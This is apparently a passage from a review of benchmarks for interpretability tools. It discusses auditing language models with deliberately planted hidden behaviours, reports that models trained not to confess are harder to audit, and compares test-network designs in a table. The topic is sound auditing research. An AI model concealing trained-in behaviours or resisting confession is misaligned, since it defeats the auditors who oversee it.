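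Auditors can also succeed without looking inside the model. The most effective tools in AuditBench used other language models to write varied prompts for the audited model. To measure what an interpretability tool adds, a tester has to run the same auditor with and without it. Even then, a tool that correctly describes the mechanism may not improve the auditor's results if good prompts already reveal the behaviour.

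How developers plant the behaviour affects how hard it is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues found that audits were easier when models had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents than when they had learned it from demonstrations. Training the models more effectively not to confess made audits harder still. In the earlier comparison of 61 models with planted quirks, the training method also strongly affected how interpretable the models were.

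The mix of training methods could therefore change which tool ranks first. In an invented example, tool A finds the behaviour in 80% of the models trained on documents and 20% of those trained on demonstrations, while tool B finds it in half of each. If three-quarters of the models learned from documents, A finds the behaviour in 65% of all models and beats B's 50%. If only a quarter did, A's score falls to 35% and B ranks first. A benchmark of this kind should therefore report results separately for each training method. A model that picked up the behaviour by accident in ordinary training might resemble neither group.

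### The designs compared

The table compares these designs with compiled and SIIT networks. The second column covers how much of the mechanism the tester knows, and the middle columns cover realism.

| Design | What the tester knows | What training chooses | Main differences from ordinary networks | Methods it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled network | Where every variable is and which parts use it | Nothing | Mostly zero weights, no superposition, nearly all-or-nothing attention | Those that return nodes, edges or directions |
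| SIIT network | Which node carries each variable, on inputs like those in training | How each node stores and computes its variable | Small and simple tasks, concentrated circuits, no normalisation | Those that return nodes and, less reliably, edges |
| Transformer Program | The exact code, but not always a summary of it | Which variables each part reads and what rules it applies | Separate dimensions for each variable, all-or-nothing choices | Those that locate variables or connections without using gradients |
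| Weight-sparse transformer | Which weights are zero | Which weights survive and what they compute | Very few connections, less superposition | Fine-grained circuit discovery, against an inferred key |
| Synthetic activations | Every feature's direction and when it is active | Nothing, as there is no network | No computation, assumed feature statistics | Sparse autoencoders and probes |
| Language model with a planted behaviour | The behaviour developers trained for | How the model produces the behaviour | Extra training aimed at one behaviour | Complete audits, with and without interpretability tools |

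Each design keeps different properties of ordinary networks, so the designs can't simply be ranked from least to most realistic. Synthetic activations have heavy superposition but no algorithm, while weight-sparse transformers learn their own algorithms but have much of the superposition removed. Planted-behaviour models probably have both superposition and learned algorithms, but nobody has a list of their features. Testing whether a method can trace a computation through overlapping features requires a network with many such features and a known computation that uses them, and none of these designs provides one.
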